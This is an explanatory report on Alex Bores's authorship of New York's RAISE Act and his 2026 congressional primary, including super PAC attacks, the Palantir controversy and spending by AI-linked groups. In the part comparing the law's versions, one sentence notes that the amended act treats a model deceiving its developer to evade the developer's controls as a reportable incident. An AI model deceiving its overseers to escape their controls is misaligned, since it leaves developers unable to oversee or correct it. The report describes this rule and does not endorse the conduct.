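# Alex Bores's RAISE Act record in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th district

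## The open seat, the RAISE Act and the super PAC that opposed its author

Alex Bores is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly. He was one of the two lead sponsors of the state's AI safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a political committee with money from AI investors and executives, had already chosen him as the first candidate it would try to defeat. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 4.0 percentage points. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the race had by then become the country's highest-profile AI fight.

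### The seat and the candidates

The seat opened on 1 September 2025, when Jerry Nadler, who had served in the House of Representatives since 1992, announced that he would not run again. His district covers the part of Manhattan between 14th Street and the northern end of Central Park, and its income per person is higher than any other district's, according to an NPR report on public radio station WYSU's site (2026). It is so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who wins the seat.

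New York's primaries are closed, so only voters registered with a party may vote in its primary. The candidate with the most votes wins, with no runoff and no minimum share, so someone could win a crowded race with well under half the vote. New York City uses ranked ballots in primaries for city offices such as mayor, but not for Congress.

Four Democrats made up the main field. Bores, born in 1990, has a master's degree in computer science and worked as a data scientist at the data-analysis company Palantir until 2019. His opponents later used that job against him. After a few years at smaller technology firms, he won an Assembly seat on the Upper East Side. He took office in January 2023 and entered the congressional race in October 2025. Lasher represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly and had once worked for Nadler. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, had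 a large social media following and had never held elected office. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, had become known as a critic of Donald Trump.

### The RAISE Act before and after the governor's rewrite

The RAISE Act covers a small number of companies and a narrow class of disasters. It applies to "frontier models", the largest AI systems, defined mainly as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The disasters must involve mass death or about a billion dollars of damage, caused for instance by a biological weapon that someone built with a model's help, or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The act does not cover most of what voters complain about in AI, such as lost jobs or higher electricity bills.

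In a memo accompanying the RAISE Act in early 2025, Bores proposed that developers be required to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) recounts that legislators cut the outside audits and the whistleblower protections before the final votes. The whistleblower protections were dropped because Bores's office believed that state labour law already covered most of the same protections. Both houses passed the reduced bill on 12 June 2025.

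A New York governor can still bargain over a bill at that point. The governor signs the original text, and in return the legislature passes a second bill, called a "chapter amendment", that changes it. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, first proposed replacing nearly the whole RAISE Act with the wording of SB 53, a weaker law that California had enacted a few months earlier. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the two sides reached a stalemate before legislators negotiated some of their provisions back in. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. The chapter amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

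In her approval message, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). In public, she presented the result as a gain, saying that the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and gives the leading technology states a common benchmark while the federal government lags behind (quoted in Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

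The table compares the bill that the legislature passed with the terms that Hochul obtained. The bill is the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and Hochul's terms are in the amendment, Senate Bill 8828, on the New York State Senate's website.

| | Legislature's text, June 2025 | Hochul's version, agreed December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers that have trained a frontier model (over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs) and spent over $100 million on such training in total. Some smaller "distilled" models, which learn from a larger model's output, also count. | All developers of models above 10²⁶ operations have some duties. The main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. |
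| Safety plans | Publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions, and put appropriate safeguards in place | Publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes in detail how the company handles catastrophic risks, and comply with it |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
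| Third-party audits | No requirement; developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No requirement; large developers describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
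| Maximum penalties | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Effective date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The largest loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under the June text, the attorney general could have sued a company for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whatever the company's own safety plan said. The amended law allows suits against a large developer over a missing document, a false statement, a failure to report an incident or a breach of the developer's own framework, so the company largely writes the standard that the state enforces. The fines are also small for firms of this size. A first fine cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, even for the smallest company that could face one.

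The change of scope probably matters less. City & State pointed out that a revenue test leaves out start-ups that raise billions and sell little, as well as Chinese companies, which tend to have lower revenues. MultiState thought both versions reach the most advanced developers, which is plainly right for the leading American laboratories. A company below the revenue line whose model is trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must still publish a basic report on each new model and disclose incidents, but it does not have to write and follow a safety framework.

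The sponsors did better on incident reporting, where they kept their 72-hour deadline (California allows 15 days). But the amendment narrowed what counts as an incident. Under the June text, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The amendment also added one kind of incident that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

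Andrew Gounardes, the bill's lead sponsor in the state Senate, told City & State that New York now had the strongest such law in the country. The claim was defensible, since California's law was the only close rival and New York's has the shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a dedicated office funded by developers. However, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's act lacks the whistleblower protections in California's law.

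Lasher co-sponsored the act, so Democrats who wanted a candidate with a record of backing AI safety legislation had at least two choices. His name is second on the Assembly bill, after Bores's and ahead of more than thirty others. The two men were also close on other AI questions. Lasher supported a moratorium on building data centres, and Bores co-sponsored a bill to impose one for a year.

### Leading the Future and its first target

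US law limits a donor's contributions to a candidate's campaign to $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle. A super PAC is a political committee that may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend them on advertisements for or against a candidate, as long as it does not contribute to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. This spending is called an "independent expenditure", and the committee must report it to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

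The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Its supporters include venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, investor Ron Conway and AI search company Perplexity. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported that Brockman and the venture firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, were among a group of technology leaders who had put in $50 million by February 2026. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reported that the super PAC's total had passed $125 million by then.

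The organisation funds two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. Each received $10 million from it in the second quarter of 2026, according to the organisation's FEC filing, as reported in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Think Big paid for advertising against Bores. Another offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation rather than candidates.

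Two political strategists lead the network. Zac Moffatt heads the Republican-aligned firm Targeted Victory. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo and later advised Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which was the model for the network. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that crypto companies spent over $130 million through super PACs on the 2024 elections, helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and backed winning Democrats who later voted for the industry's legislation. Congress became much friendlier to cryptocurrency afterwards.

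Leading the Future wanted Congress to replace state AI rules with a single national set. Lobbyists for light regulation failed twice in 2025 to persuade Congress to adopt federal pre-emption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In December President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override those laws, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the industry still needed votes in the House and Senate for a lasting change. At its launch the super PAC had promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and the politicians who support them (Fortune, 2025).

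On 17 November 2025, the super PAC named Bores as its first target. The RAISE Act had passed five months earlier and Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it, so the super PAC was attacking the stronger June text. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*, a copy of a CNBC report, includes much of the statement by Moffatt and Vlasto. They accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI. They argued that the RAISE Act was a clear example of the patchwork of uninformed and bureaucratic state laws that would slow American progress and let China win the race. They added that bills like it would limit economic growth, expose users to foreign manipulation and undermine national security. They wanted one clear and consistent national framework instead.

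The complaint about a patchwork had some substance in November, because the June text and California's new law used different thresholds, deadlines and penalties. It had much less after Hochul brought the two laws close together in December, but Leading the Future continued its campaign. The claim about growth is harder to reconcile with either version of the act, since both covered only companies that had trained a frontier model.

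These arguments about the bill also don't explain why the super PAC singled out Bores, since they applied equally to its co-sponsors. Gounardes was not running for the seat. Lasher was, but Bores had written the bill and led it through the Assembly, and Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* describes the pledge to keep him out of the House as payback for that work. The super PAC also promised to "aggressively oppose" policymakers and candidates in other states.

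## How Bores presented the law and answered the attack ads

### From affordability to AI

Bores did not plan to centre the race on AI. He at first stressed affordability bills and resistance to federal pre-emption, according to a New Yorker article of May 2026. That month he told a panel of journalists, in the New York Editorial Board's interview *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), that the super PAC Leading the Future had turned the race into a test of whether anyone could try to regulate AI at all. Those "were not the stakes when I declared", he said. But AI was important to his campaign from the start. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge* (2025) already called his run "AI-focused" the day after the super PAC named him as its target.

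Bores immediately used the super PAC's announcement in his campaign message. According to Politico's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, he admitted that it rattled him at first but reasoned that it lifted him above more than half a dozen rivals. On the day of the announcement, he told a workshop in Washington that he appreciated how open the group was about its motive: "I just basically forward that to my constituents." On X, he listed his computer science degree, two patents and nearly a decade in technology. If his opponents feared regulation by people who understood their business, he wrote, "they are telling on themselves" (quoted by Common Dreams).

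In December, Bores still presented AI as part of a wider economic message. He told Zeballos-Roig (2025), in *AI is coming for jobs*, that AI safety fit the affordability platform on which Zohran Mamdani had just won the mayor's race, and that a universal basic income would be part of the answer if AI upended work. By February, Axios described AI safety as central to his campaign. A few days before the vote, NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) called AI regulation the campaign's "central pillar".

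Polling supported Bores's position on AI regulation. Zeballos-Roig cited a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted AI safety rules even if development slowed as a result. But people can favour a policy without choosing a candidate because of it. Ben Smith, one of the journalists on the panel in May, told Bores that AI was not among the top five issues that voters name.

### "The strongest AI safety law in the country"

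Bores made bolder claims about the act after Hochul's rewrite weakened it. Common Dreams reported that he called the legislature's version "light-touch" while promoting it in 2025. In 2026, he called the rewritten act "the strongest AI safety law in the country". Both descriptions can be true, because there were few comparable laws.

The RAISE Act is not very far ahead of California's law, judging by a comparison by two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026). They found that the final act copies California's wording in many places, borrows its definitions of catastrophic risk and of a critical safety incident, and has the same core transparency requirements. They called the remaining differences "minor but meaningful".

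Bores told the New York Editorial Board that the act went "a number of steps beyond" California's SB 53, citing more detailed disclosure, more detailed safety plans and a new state agency. The agency is his best evidence because it can create new transparency requirements by regulation, so New York's rules could tighten without another bill, whereas California gave the work to existing agencies. The act's shorter reporting deadline also supports his claim, but its lack of whistleblower protections counts against it. His point about safety plans is weaker, since Phillips-Robins and Singer treat the two laws' central requirements as identical. It is therefore fair to call the act the "strongest", though it is only slightly stronger than one other state's law.

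He was candid about this when journalists pressed him. He told the panel that the governor's edits "did significantly water down the bill", that the law was weaker than what the legislature had passed and weaker still than his own earlier drafts, and that he was "embarrassed" on the country's behalf that it was the strongest. He left these qualifications out of the short version of the claim, and in June he exaggerated it by telling NOTUS that he had passed the law "over the objection of Donald Trump's executive order". The legislature had passed the bill six months before Trump signed that order, and only the governor's signature and the weakening amendment came afterwards.

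In the same interview he argued that voters would care about AI because it was already affecting their lives, and gave the example of a child who becomes obsessed with a chatbot. The RAISE Act does not address that problem, so Bores needed a broader programme than the law he wrote in order to talk about AI in terms that most voters would recognise.

### The 43-point platform

Bores released an AI policy plan on 12 February 2026 and later said it had 43 points. According to Axios, the plan would require age checks and parental consent for children's use of AI tools, set safety rules for chatbots, penalise malicious deepfakes and create a national data privacy law. It would also require companies to report changes in jobs that resulted from AI. Axios noted that Congress had failed for more than a decade to pass a privacy law.

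Only one part of the platform covered the same models as the RAISE Act, and it went further than the act. Bores proposed independent safety testing of powerful models, which would restore at the federal level the outside review that legislators had cut from his New York bill. He also wanted the United States to agree on standards with its allies to prevent an AI arms race.

The platform included an "AI dividend", and in April he published a separate plan for it, which Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes. The government would make direct payments to Americans "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". The money would also pay for job training and for public oversight of AI. It would come from three places:

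- a "token tax", which the plan's memo calls a modest tax on AI consumption (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and many AI companies charge by the token);
- public shares in the leading AI companies;
- changes to the tax code that would make it less attractive to invest in AI that reduces work.

Bores compared the dividend to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. The comparison suits a payment that may never be needed, but it doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how to decide when displacement has become "meaningful". Economists may well disagree about whether AI or an ordinary downturn caused a given wave of layoffs. Bores also used the plan to challenge the companies, whose leaders had been warning about job losses and suggesting ways to share their wealth. He told Axios that their talk was "window dressing"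 if they would not support the plan.

The platform would stop utilities from passing the cost of data centres' new demand on to residents. Bores told the New York Editorial Board that an AI company would move ahead of competitors in the queue for permits and connections if it agreed to run on a very high share of renewable energy, pay for its own connection and grid upgrades, and pay a premium to improve the wider grid. He wanted Congress to do this because companies could play individual states off against one another. This policy is much friendlier to construction than the one-year moratorium he co-sponsored in Albany, although a state could pause building while Congress wrote the rules.

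Bores also used his platform to answer the super PAC's official complaint. He told the panel that Leading the Future wanted a national framework and that "part of my platform is a national framework", so its backers should have supported him. This answer left out a disagreement about what the framework should do. Leading the Future wanted national rules to replace the states' rules. Bores, asked whether states should be able to pass rules stronger than the federal ones, said yes, "in most cases".

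### The advertisements

Before any advertisements appeared, Bores told Politico he was sure the super PAC would not attack him on AI, the issue it cared about, "because they're in the wrong." But the first advertisement, in December 2025, was a 42-second attack on the RAISE Act, which Hochul had not yet signed. The narrator said the bill would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, "CRUSH innovation" and cost New York jobs.

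The same advertisement linked Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive serving a prison sentence for fraud. Its makers showed Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit and asked whether he and Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". The link was that Bores had co-hosted a fundraiser for Hochul which, the New York Times had reported, "proponents of effective altruism" attended. Bankman-Fried had once been a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and that includes many people who worry about AI. None of this shows that the two men had any dealings or that Bankman-Fried had any part in the bill.

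A better criticism of the fundraiser was that it raised $250,000 for the governor while she was deciding what to do with Bores's bill. Ethics experts called the arrangement unusual, as Zeballos-Roig recounts. Bores answered that he was "a team player" who had raised money for many colleagues. He called the super PAC's hostility "a badge of honor".

Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told Politico that the group wanted to show Bores as an "outlier" from the "doomer" world. Bores rejects that label. He pays for two AI chatbots and hopes that AI will help people with autoimmune diseases, such as his mother. But when the New York Editorial Board asked him about the chance of human extinction from AI, he cited a 10 per cent figure from polling of AI researchers and agreed that it was reasonable.

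The super PAC's affiliate Think Big left the RAISE Act out of its next advertisement, in late January 2026. By then Leading the Future had accepted the amended version of the law, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The 30-second spot was about Palantir's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Bores had worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019, and the narrator accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE" and "powering their deportations". Federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the Democrats in the race wanted to abolish ICE.

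Vlasto did not claim that the subject had much to do with AI policy. "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue," he told Politico. The group also favored the Palantir attack in its spending, putting about $1 million into that advertisement by mid-February, compared with nearly $120,000 into airing the December one.

In a cease-and-desist letter to Think Big and the television stations, Bores's campaign called the claims "false and defamatory". City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports that Think Big refused to back down and that Vlasto demanded a full account of Bores's work and pay at Palantir. The advertisement did not mention that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, backed Leading the Future. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. The distinction is thin, because both affiliates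 get money from the same parent.

In early February the network released another online ad, about Palantir employees who were donating to Bores. It did not say how much they had given. By Bores's count in October, current employees had contributed $15,200 of the $1.2 million he raised on his first day, or just over 1 per cent. Bores replied by thanking the group for its "transparency" in showing that he was the biggest obstacle to its "quest for unbridled power".

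By June, Think Big was claiming in an advertisement that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores. Think Big's own money came from AI investors and executives.

### Why he left Palantir

The January advertisement went beyond the evidence. Bores says that he never worked on the ICE contract, and no public record shows that he did. His projects were for the Department of Justice, Veterans Affairs and other agencies. His campaign also said that the software in a 2018 patent bearing his name had helped the Justice Department read banks' loan records and had not been used in ICE work. But when he left Palantir, he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government.

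City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) describes a problem with the dates in his account of leaving. In 2022 he said that he quit "when they made the decision to renew" the ICE contract without safeguards he had recommended. But he left in March 2019, and Palantir did not renew the contract until that August. His spokeswoman, Alyssa Cass, said he had expected the renewal and had made plans to leave once it was clear that Palantir would not keep its software away from deportations. The Intercept had reported in 2017 that ICE's deportation arm was using the system, so he stayed well over a year after the problem became public. He also had another job waiting, at a company that sold anti-money-laundering software to banks.

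Other details count in Bores's favour. Cass said that Bores turned down an offer of stock options, refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and declined a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract. Bores also gave ICE as his reason for leaving in 2022, years before the super PAC existed, and a March profile in City & State (2025) repeated it. Most likely, the ICE work was a real reason for leaving, but he planned his departure at his own pace, and "I quit over the contract" makes it sound more sudden than it was.

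In February, Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) added to the questions about Bores's time at Palantir by reporting a workplace complaint against him. The complaint does not establish misconduct or show that he left for a different reason.

Five current and former Palantir employees told Fast Company that they saw the ad campaign as opportunistic, and some thought it misrepresented Bores's record (Nichols, 2026, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*). Bores also drew criticism from outside the AI industry. The head of Arc of Justice, a civil rights group, argued in January that New York should not send to Washington people whose careers had been part of the "machinery" behind ICE.

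The attack influenced at least some voters. In one phone call, a voter at first rejected Bores as "the Palantir guy", but later gave him $500. Explaining himself at length may have helped Bores win over such voters, but he could not call everyone who had seen a 30-second advertisement.

### The contrast with Lasher and the June debates

Bores wanted voters to see the primary as a choice between regulated and unregulated AI. He told the panel in May that about 10 per cent of Americans wanted to stop AI, another 10 per cent wanted to "let it rip", and the remaining 80 per cent, himself included, wanted some say in how it developed. He warned that if he lost, members of Congress would conclude that regulating AI ends careers. By this argument, voting for any of his rivals meant supporting unregulated AI, whatever that rival believed.

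That is a reasonable argument about what other politicians would infer, but it describes Lasher poorly. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Bores could not name a policy on which the two disagreed.

Their voting records did differ. Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, by a writer who had hosted a fundraiser for Lasher, cites Politico's finding that Bores was often the only Democrat to vote against Lasher's AI bills. These included limits on banks' use of AI in lending and employers' use of it in hiring, and a study of AI's effect on jobs in the state. Bores objected mostly that the bills were too broad, and even this writer conceded that he might have a point, since well-meant laws are often badly drafted. But the votes let Lasher present himself as more consistent in regulating the AI that people encounter at work or at the bank.

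The first televised debate, on 4 June, opened with a question about protecting jobs. City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026) reports that Lasher responded by calling himself the one candidate who had "voted consistently for regulation of artificial intelligence". Lasher and Schlossberg spent much of the evening on the companies and investors behind Bores's supporters. Bores replied that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won, and dismissed the attacks as Trump's "disinformation" coming "from inside the party".

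Schlossberg made the only criticism about the content of regulation. He called Bores's approach "a dream come true" for technology companies because it would give them too much control (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*). He had a point about the amended RAISE Act, which leaves much of the standard-setting to the companies, but it was an odd charge against Bores, who had fought for a stricter text and wanted outside testing of models.

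Three of the five commercials shown during a break in the debate were about Bores. One was Think Big's "bought and sold" advertisement, and the other two supported him. After the break, he told viewers that he was nothing like the man in the texts, mailers and television spots. Conway called the evening a "triangular firing squad".

A later debate, on the Spectrum cable channel, went much the same way. In Goldiner's *NY's 12th District candidates Lasher, Bores and Schlossberg spar over AI*, the clearest policy dispute is over military aid to Israel, which Schlossberg wanted to restrict and Bores and Lasher did not. On AI, Bores said that he had been "leading the fight in regulating this technology" while Congress was "missing the boat". Lasher returned to the subject of the super PAC's January advertisement. "I chose public service," he told Bores. "You chose Palantir."

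## How the attacks brought publicity and money, and how rivals used the money against him

### Thanking the super PAC

In *Alex Bores*, an essay for The Nation, Bores (2026) recalled that a caller told him on 16 November 2025, the day before the public announcement, that Leading the Future would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later the super PAC raised the figure to at least $10 million. His campaign used the public announcement to raise money, and he thanked the super PAC in an interview with WIRED: "I couldn't imagine a better partner this week."

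The thanks were a joke, but he did gain from the announcement. It gave him an opponent whose donors included prominent Trump supporters, and the district is one of the most Democratic in the country. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an allied advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, said in a press release the same day that the attacks would "bolster" his reputation as a champion of AI safety. The release also described the RAISE Act as protection against "dangerous AI chatbots, which are already claiming young people's lives", which made the law sound broader than it was.

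Bores used the same argument until the end. In the essay, published in June, he cited Franklin Roosevelt, who welcomed the hatred of the rich in 1936. Bores called the super PAC's spending "in its way, a credential". His campaign told supporters that Leading the Future was running "one of the most politically inept advertising campaigns in recent memory". *Consider Supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal to donors in the effective altruism movement, repeated that line and claimed that the attack ads left out AI safety because the super PAC's position was so unpopular. That was true of the Palantir ads, but the first attack ad was about the RAISE Act.

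### The campaign's own fundraising

Donors worried about AI were giving to Bores before anyone attacked him. He filed the FEC's *Statement of Candidacy* (2025) on 20 October, four weeks before the super PAC's announcement. *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, an online post, urged readers to give that day, because campaigns publish their first-day totals and a large total helps to win endorsements. The writer planned to give $7,000, the legal maximum for the primary and general elections combined, and called the campaign one of the best opportunities so far to reduce existential risk from AI (the risk that it causes human extinction or a comparable disaster). Bores raised $1.2 million that first day.

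This limits how much of his fundraising the attacks can explain. His total at the end of 2025 was $2.2 million, according to City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores' donations come from NY-12* (2026), so more than half of that year's money came on the first day. By 3 June 2026 he had raised $3.65 million. Even if the attacks had prompted every later gift, which surely overstates their effect, a third of that total would have come before them.

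Donations also slowed. After the first day, Bores raised roughly $100,000 a week for the rest of 2025, then about $65,000 a week from January to early June, when the super PAC was advertising against him. The weekly averages may not show a burst of donations in late November, but there was no lasting surge. Bores led the field in fundraising at the start of the year, but by 3 June Conway had passed him with $6.65 million and Schlossberg with $3.92 million. Among the main candidates, only Lasher, with $2.62 million, had raised less than Bores.

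Much of Bores's money came from outside New York. City & State found that donors living in the district had given only 12 per cent of it by the end of 2025. Almost half came from California, and Berkeley, a city of about 122,000 people, gave him slightly more than all of Manhattan did. Manhattan supplied 16 per cent of Bores's money (about $350,000), 41 per cent of Schlossberg's and 68 per cent of Lasher's (about $950,000). Lasher's campaign manager, Caroline Crowell, said "we're gonna get crushed in those Berkeley election districts".

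The low percentage partly reflects how much Bores raised elsewhere. The 12 per cent from the district came to more than $260,000, which City & State judged to be in line with his main rivals. His spokeswoman, Alyssa Cass, defended the outside money by citing the super PAC and said he was raising money "from ordinary Americans wherever he can get it". But Bores raised $1.2 million in a day from a national network, so his donations would have come disproportionately from outside the district even without the super PAC.

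That network included workers at AI companies. According to Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, part of a campaign finance tracker that uses FEC filings, Anthropic employees had given $186,000 in 56 contributions by early June, Google employees $73,800, and OpenAI employees $57,500. With smaller sums from Microsoft and Meta employees, these contributions made up about a tenth of what Bores had raised.

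Late donations also came from across the country. The FEC's *48-Hour Notice of Contributions/Loans Received* (2026), which the campaign filed on 9 June, lists eleven people who gave a total of $27,200 on one day. Five lived in New York City and the others in six states from Massachusetts to Oregon. One worked for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group.

The campaign adapted its appeal to its audience. It asked for help to "promote AI safety" in Congress on one *Alex Bores* donation page on ActBlue, the main fundraising platform for Democrats. Another page opened with the claim that Trump and "a handful of billionaires" controlled the government, and its appeal did not mention AI.

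### A local race as a proxy war

National coverage first focused on Bores and his attackers, then shifted to the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI once he had money behind him. On 19 February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported the first $450,000 for Bores from an Anthropic-backed committee and called the district "the first battleground for rival AI companies". By June, the Associated Press was describing a "proxy battle" in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). After the vote, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave the two companies the most prominence.

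The attacks brought Bores far more attention than a second-term assemblyman could normally expect. Brown and colleagues wrote that he had become a nationally known "cautionary tale" of an underdog facing large amounts of technology money. According to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), the advertisements, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. That is a reporter's judgement of the spending on both sides, not a measurement, so it doesn't show that the attacks alone helped him.

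Accounts of the race as a proxy war over AI regulation left out that Bores's main rival, Lasher, also supported the RAISE Act. Morten Bay, a research fellow at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the core divide was regulation, "whether you're for or against it". That was a fair description of the donors but not of the candidates. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs Public First, the network that supported Bores, said of Lasher, "He's very good on AI issues too." Carson wanted Bores to win but thought his own side would win either way.

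Calling the two sides OpenAI and Anthropic was also imprecise. Leading the Future's money came from OpenAI's president and from investors, not from OpenAI itself, and some OpenAI employees were giving to Bores. Anthropic was one of several funders on the other side. "Pro-regulation and anti-regulation donors" would have been more accurate, but a feud between the makers of ChatGPT and Claude was easier to explain and made a better headline.

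Some coverage also missed how the balance of money had changed. On the morning of the primary, The New Republic published Janssen (2026), *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, whose full headline adds "to Tank This NY Democrat". By then, groups supporting Bores had spent more than twice as much as the group attacking him.

### Who spent what

Outside money shifted in Bores's favour during the spring. When the first $450,000 supporting him arrived in February, Leading the Future's side had already spent $1.1 million against him. By early June, Transformer's tracker showed $5.50 million for Bores and $4.17 million against him.

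Most of the supporting money came late. Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic super PAC, reported spending $3.90 million on the race in its 10 June filing with the FEC (2026). Its final total was $15.03 million, so it spent roughly $11 million in the last two weeks, or about $800,000 a day. *Tech Influence Watch*, Citation Needed's database of technology money in politics, lists payments for television and newspaper advertisements, digital billboards and a $3,330 billboard on a truck. Think Big spent a larger share of its money earlier. It had already reported $6.46 million in its own 10 June filing with the FEC (2026), and it added only about $1.7 million after that.

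The table gives the latest figures for each group. The figures for the two largest AI committees come from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Think Big*, which cover filings up to 1 December 2026. WYSU gives the amount for You Can Push Back, and Rogelberg gives the Bloomberg figure. The smaller groups' totals are incomplete. Transformer's *Dream NYC* stops at 4 June, and the amount for Guardrails Alliance is the sum of two advertising purchases that Citation Needed lists for 18 June.

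| Group | Main funder | Side | Spending on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First network | For Bores | $15.03 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | For Bores | $3.3 million (he had pledged about $3.5 million) |
| Dream NYC | Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic researcher | For Bores | At least $0.58 million |
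| Guardrails Alliance | Not listed | For Bores | At least $0.29 million |
| Group supporting Lasher | Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Lasher | About $10 million |

Press totals differ because they cover different groups and dates. Press reports put the total for all pro-Bores groups at $19.26 million and for Jobs and Democracy PAC alone at $13.1 million. Adding the $8 million against Bores to the larger figure gives Rogelberg's total of about $27 million. Her headline calls this a war between Anthropic and OpenAI, which treats all the pro-Bores money, including Larsen's, as Anthropic's.

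WYSU's $23 million figure covers only groups linked to the two companies and matches the combined amount for Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big in the table. WYSU also reports a total of more than $29 million for all AI and technology groups. That leaves at least $2.5 million for the smaller pro-Bores groups, well above the partial amounts in the table.

The total for Jobs and Democracy PAC later rose from $13.1 million to $15.03 million, an increase almost equal to the gap between $27 million and $29 million. The rise may be due to late filings or to how people counted repeated entries. Citation Needed lists six payments of $294,142 each for digital advertising between 15 and 17 June. These could be instalments, or the same purchase reported more than once. Anyone who removed them as duplicates would have reached a lower total.

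Think Big's purchases are harder to trace. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that the watchdog group filed with the FEC in May. The complaint alleged that Think Big and its sister committee hid their real suppliers by paying through shell companies. The allegation does not affect the spending totals.

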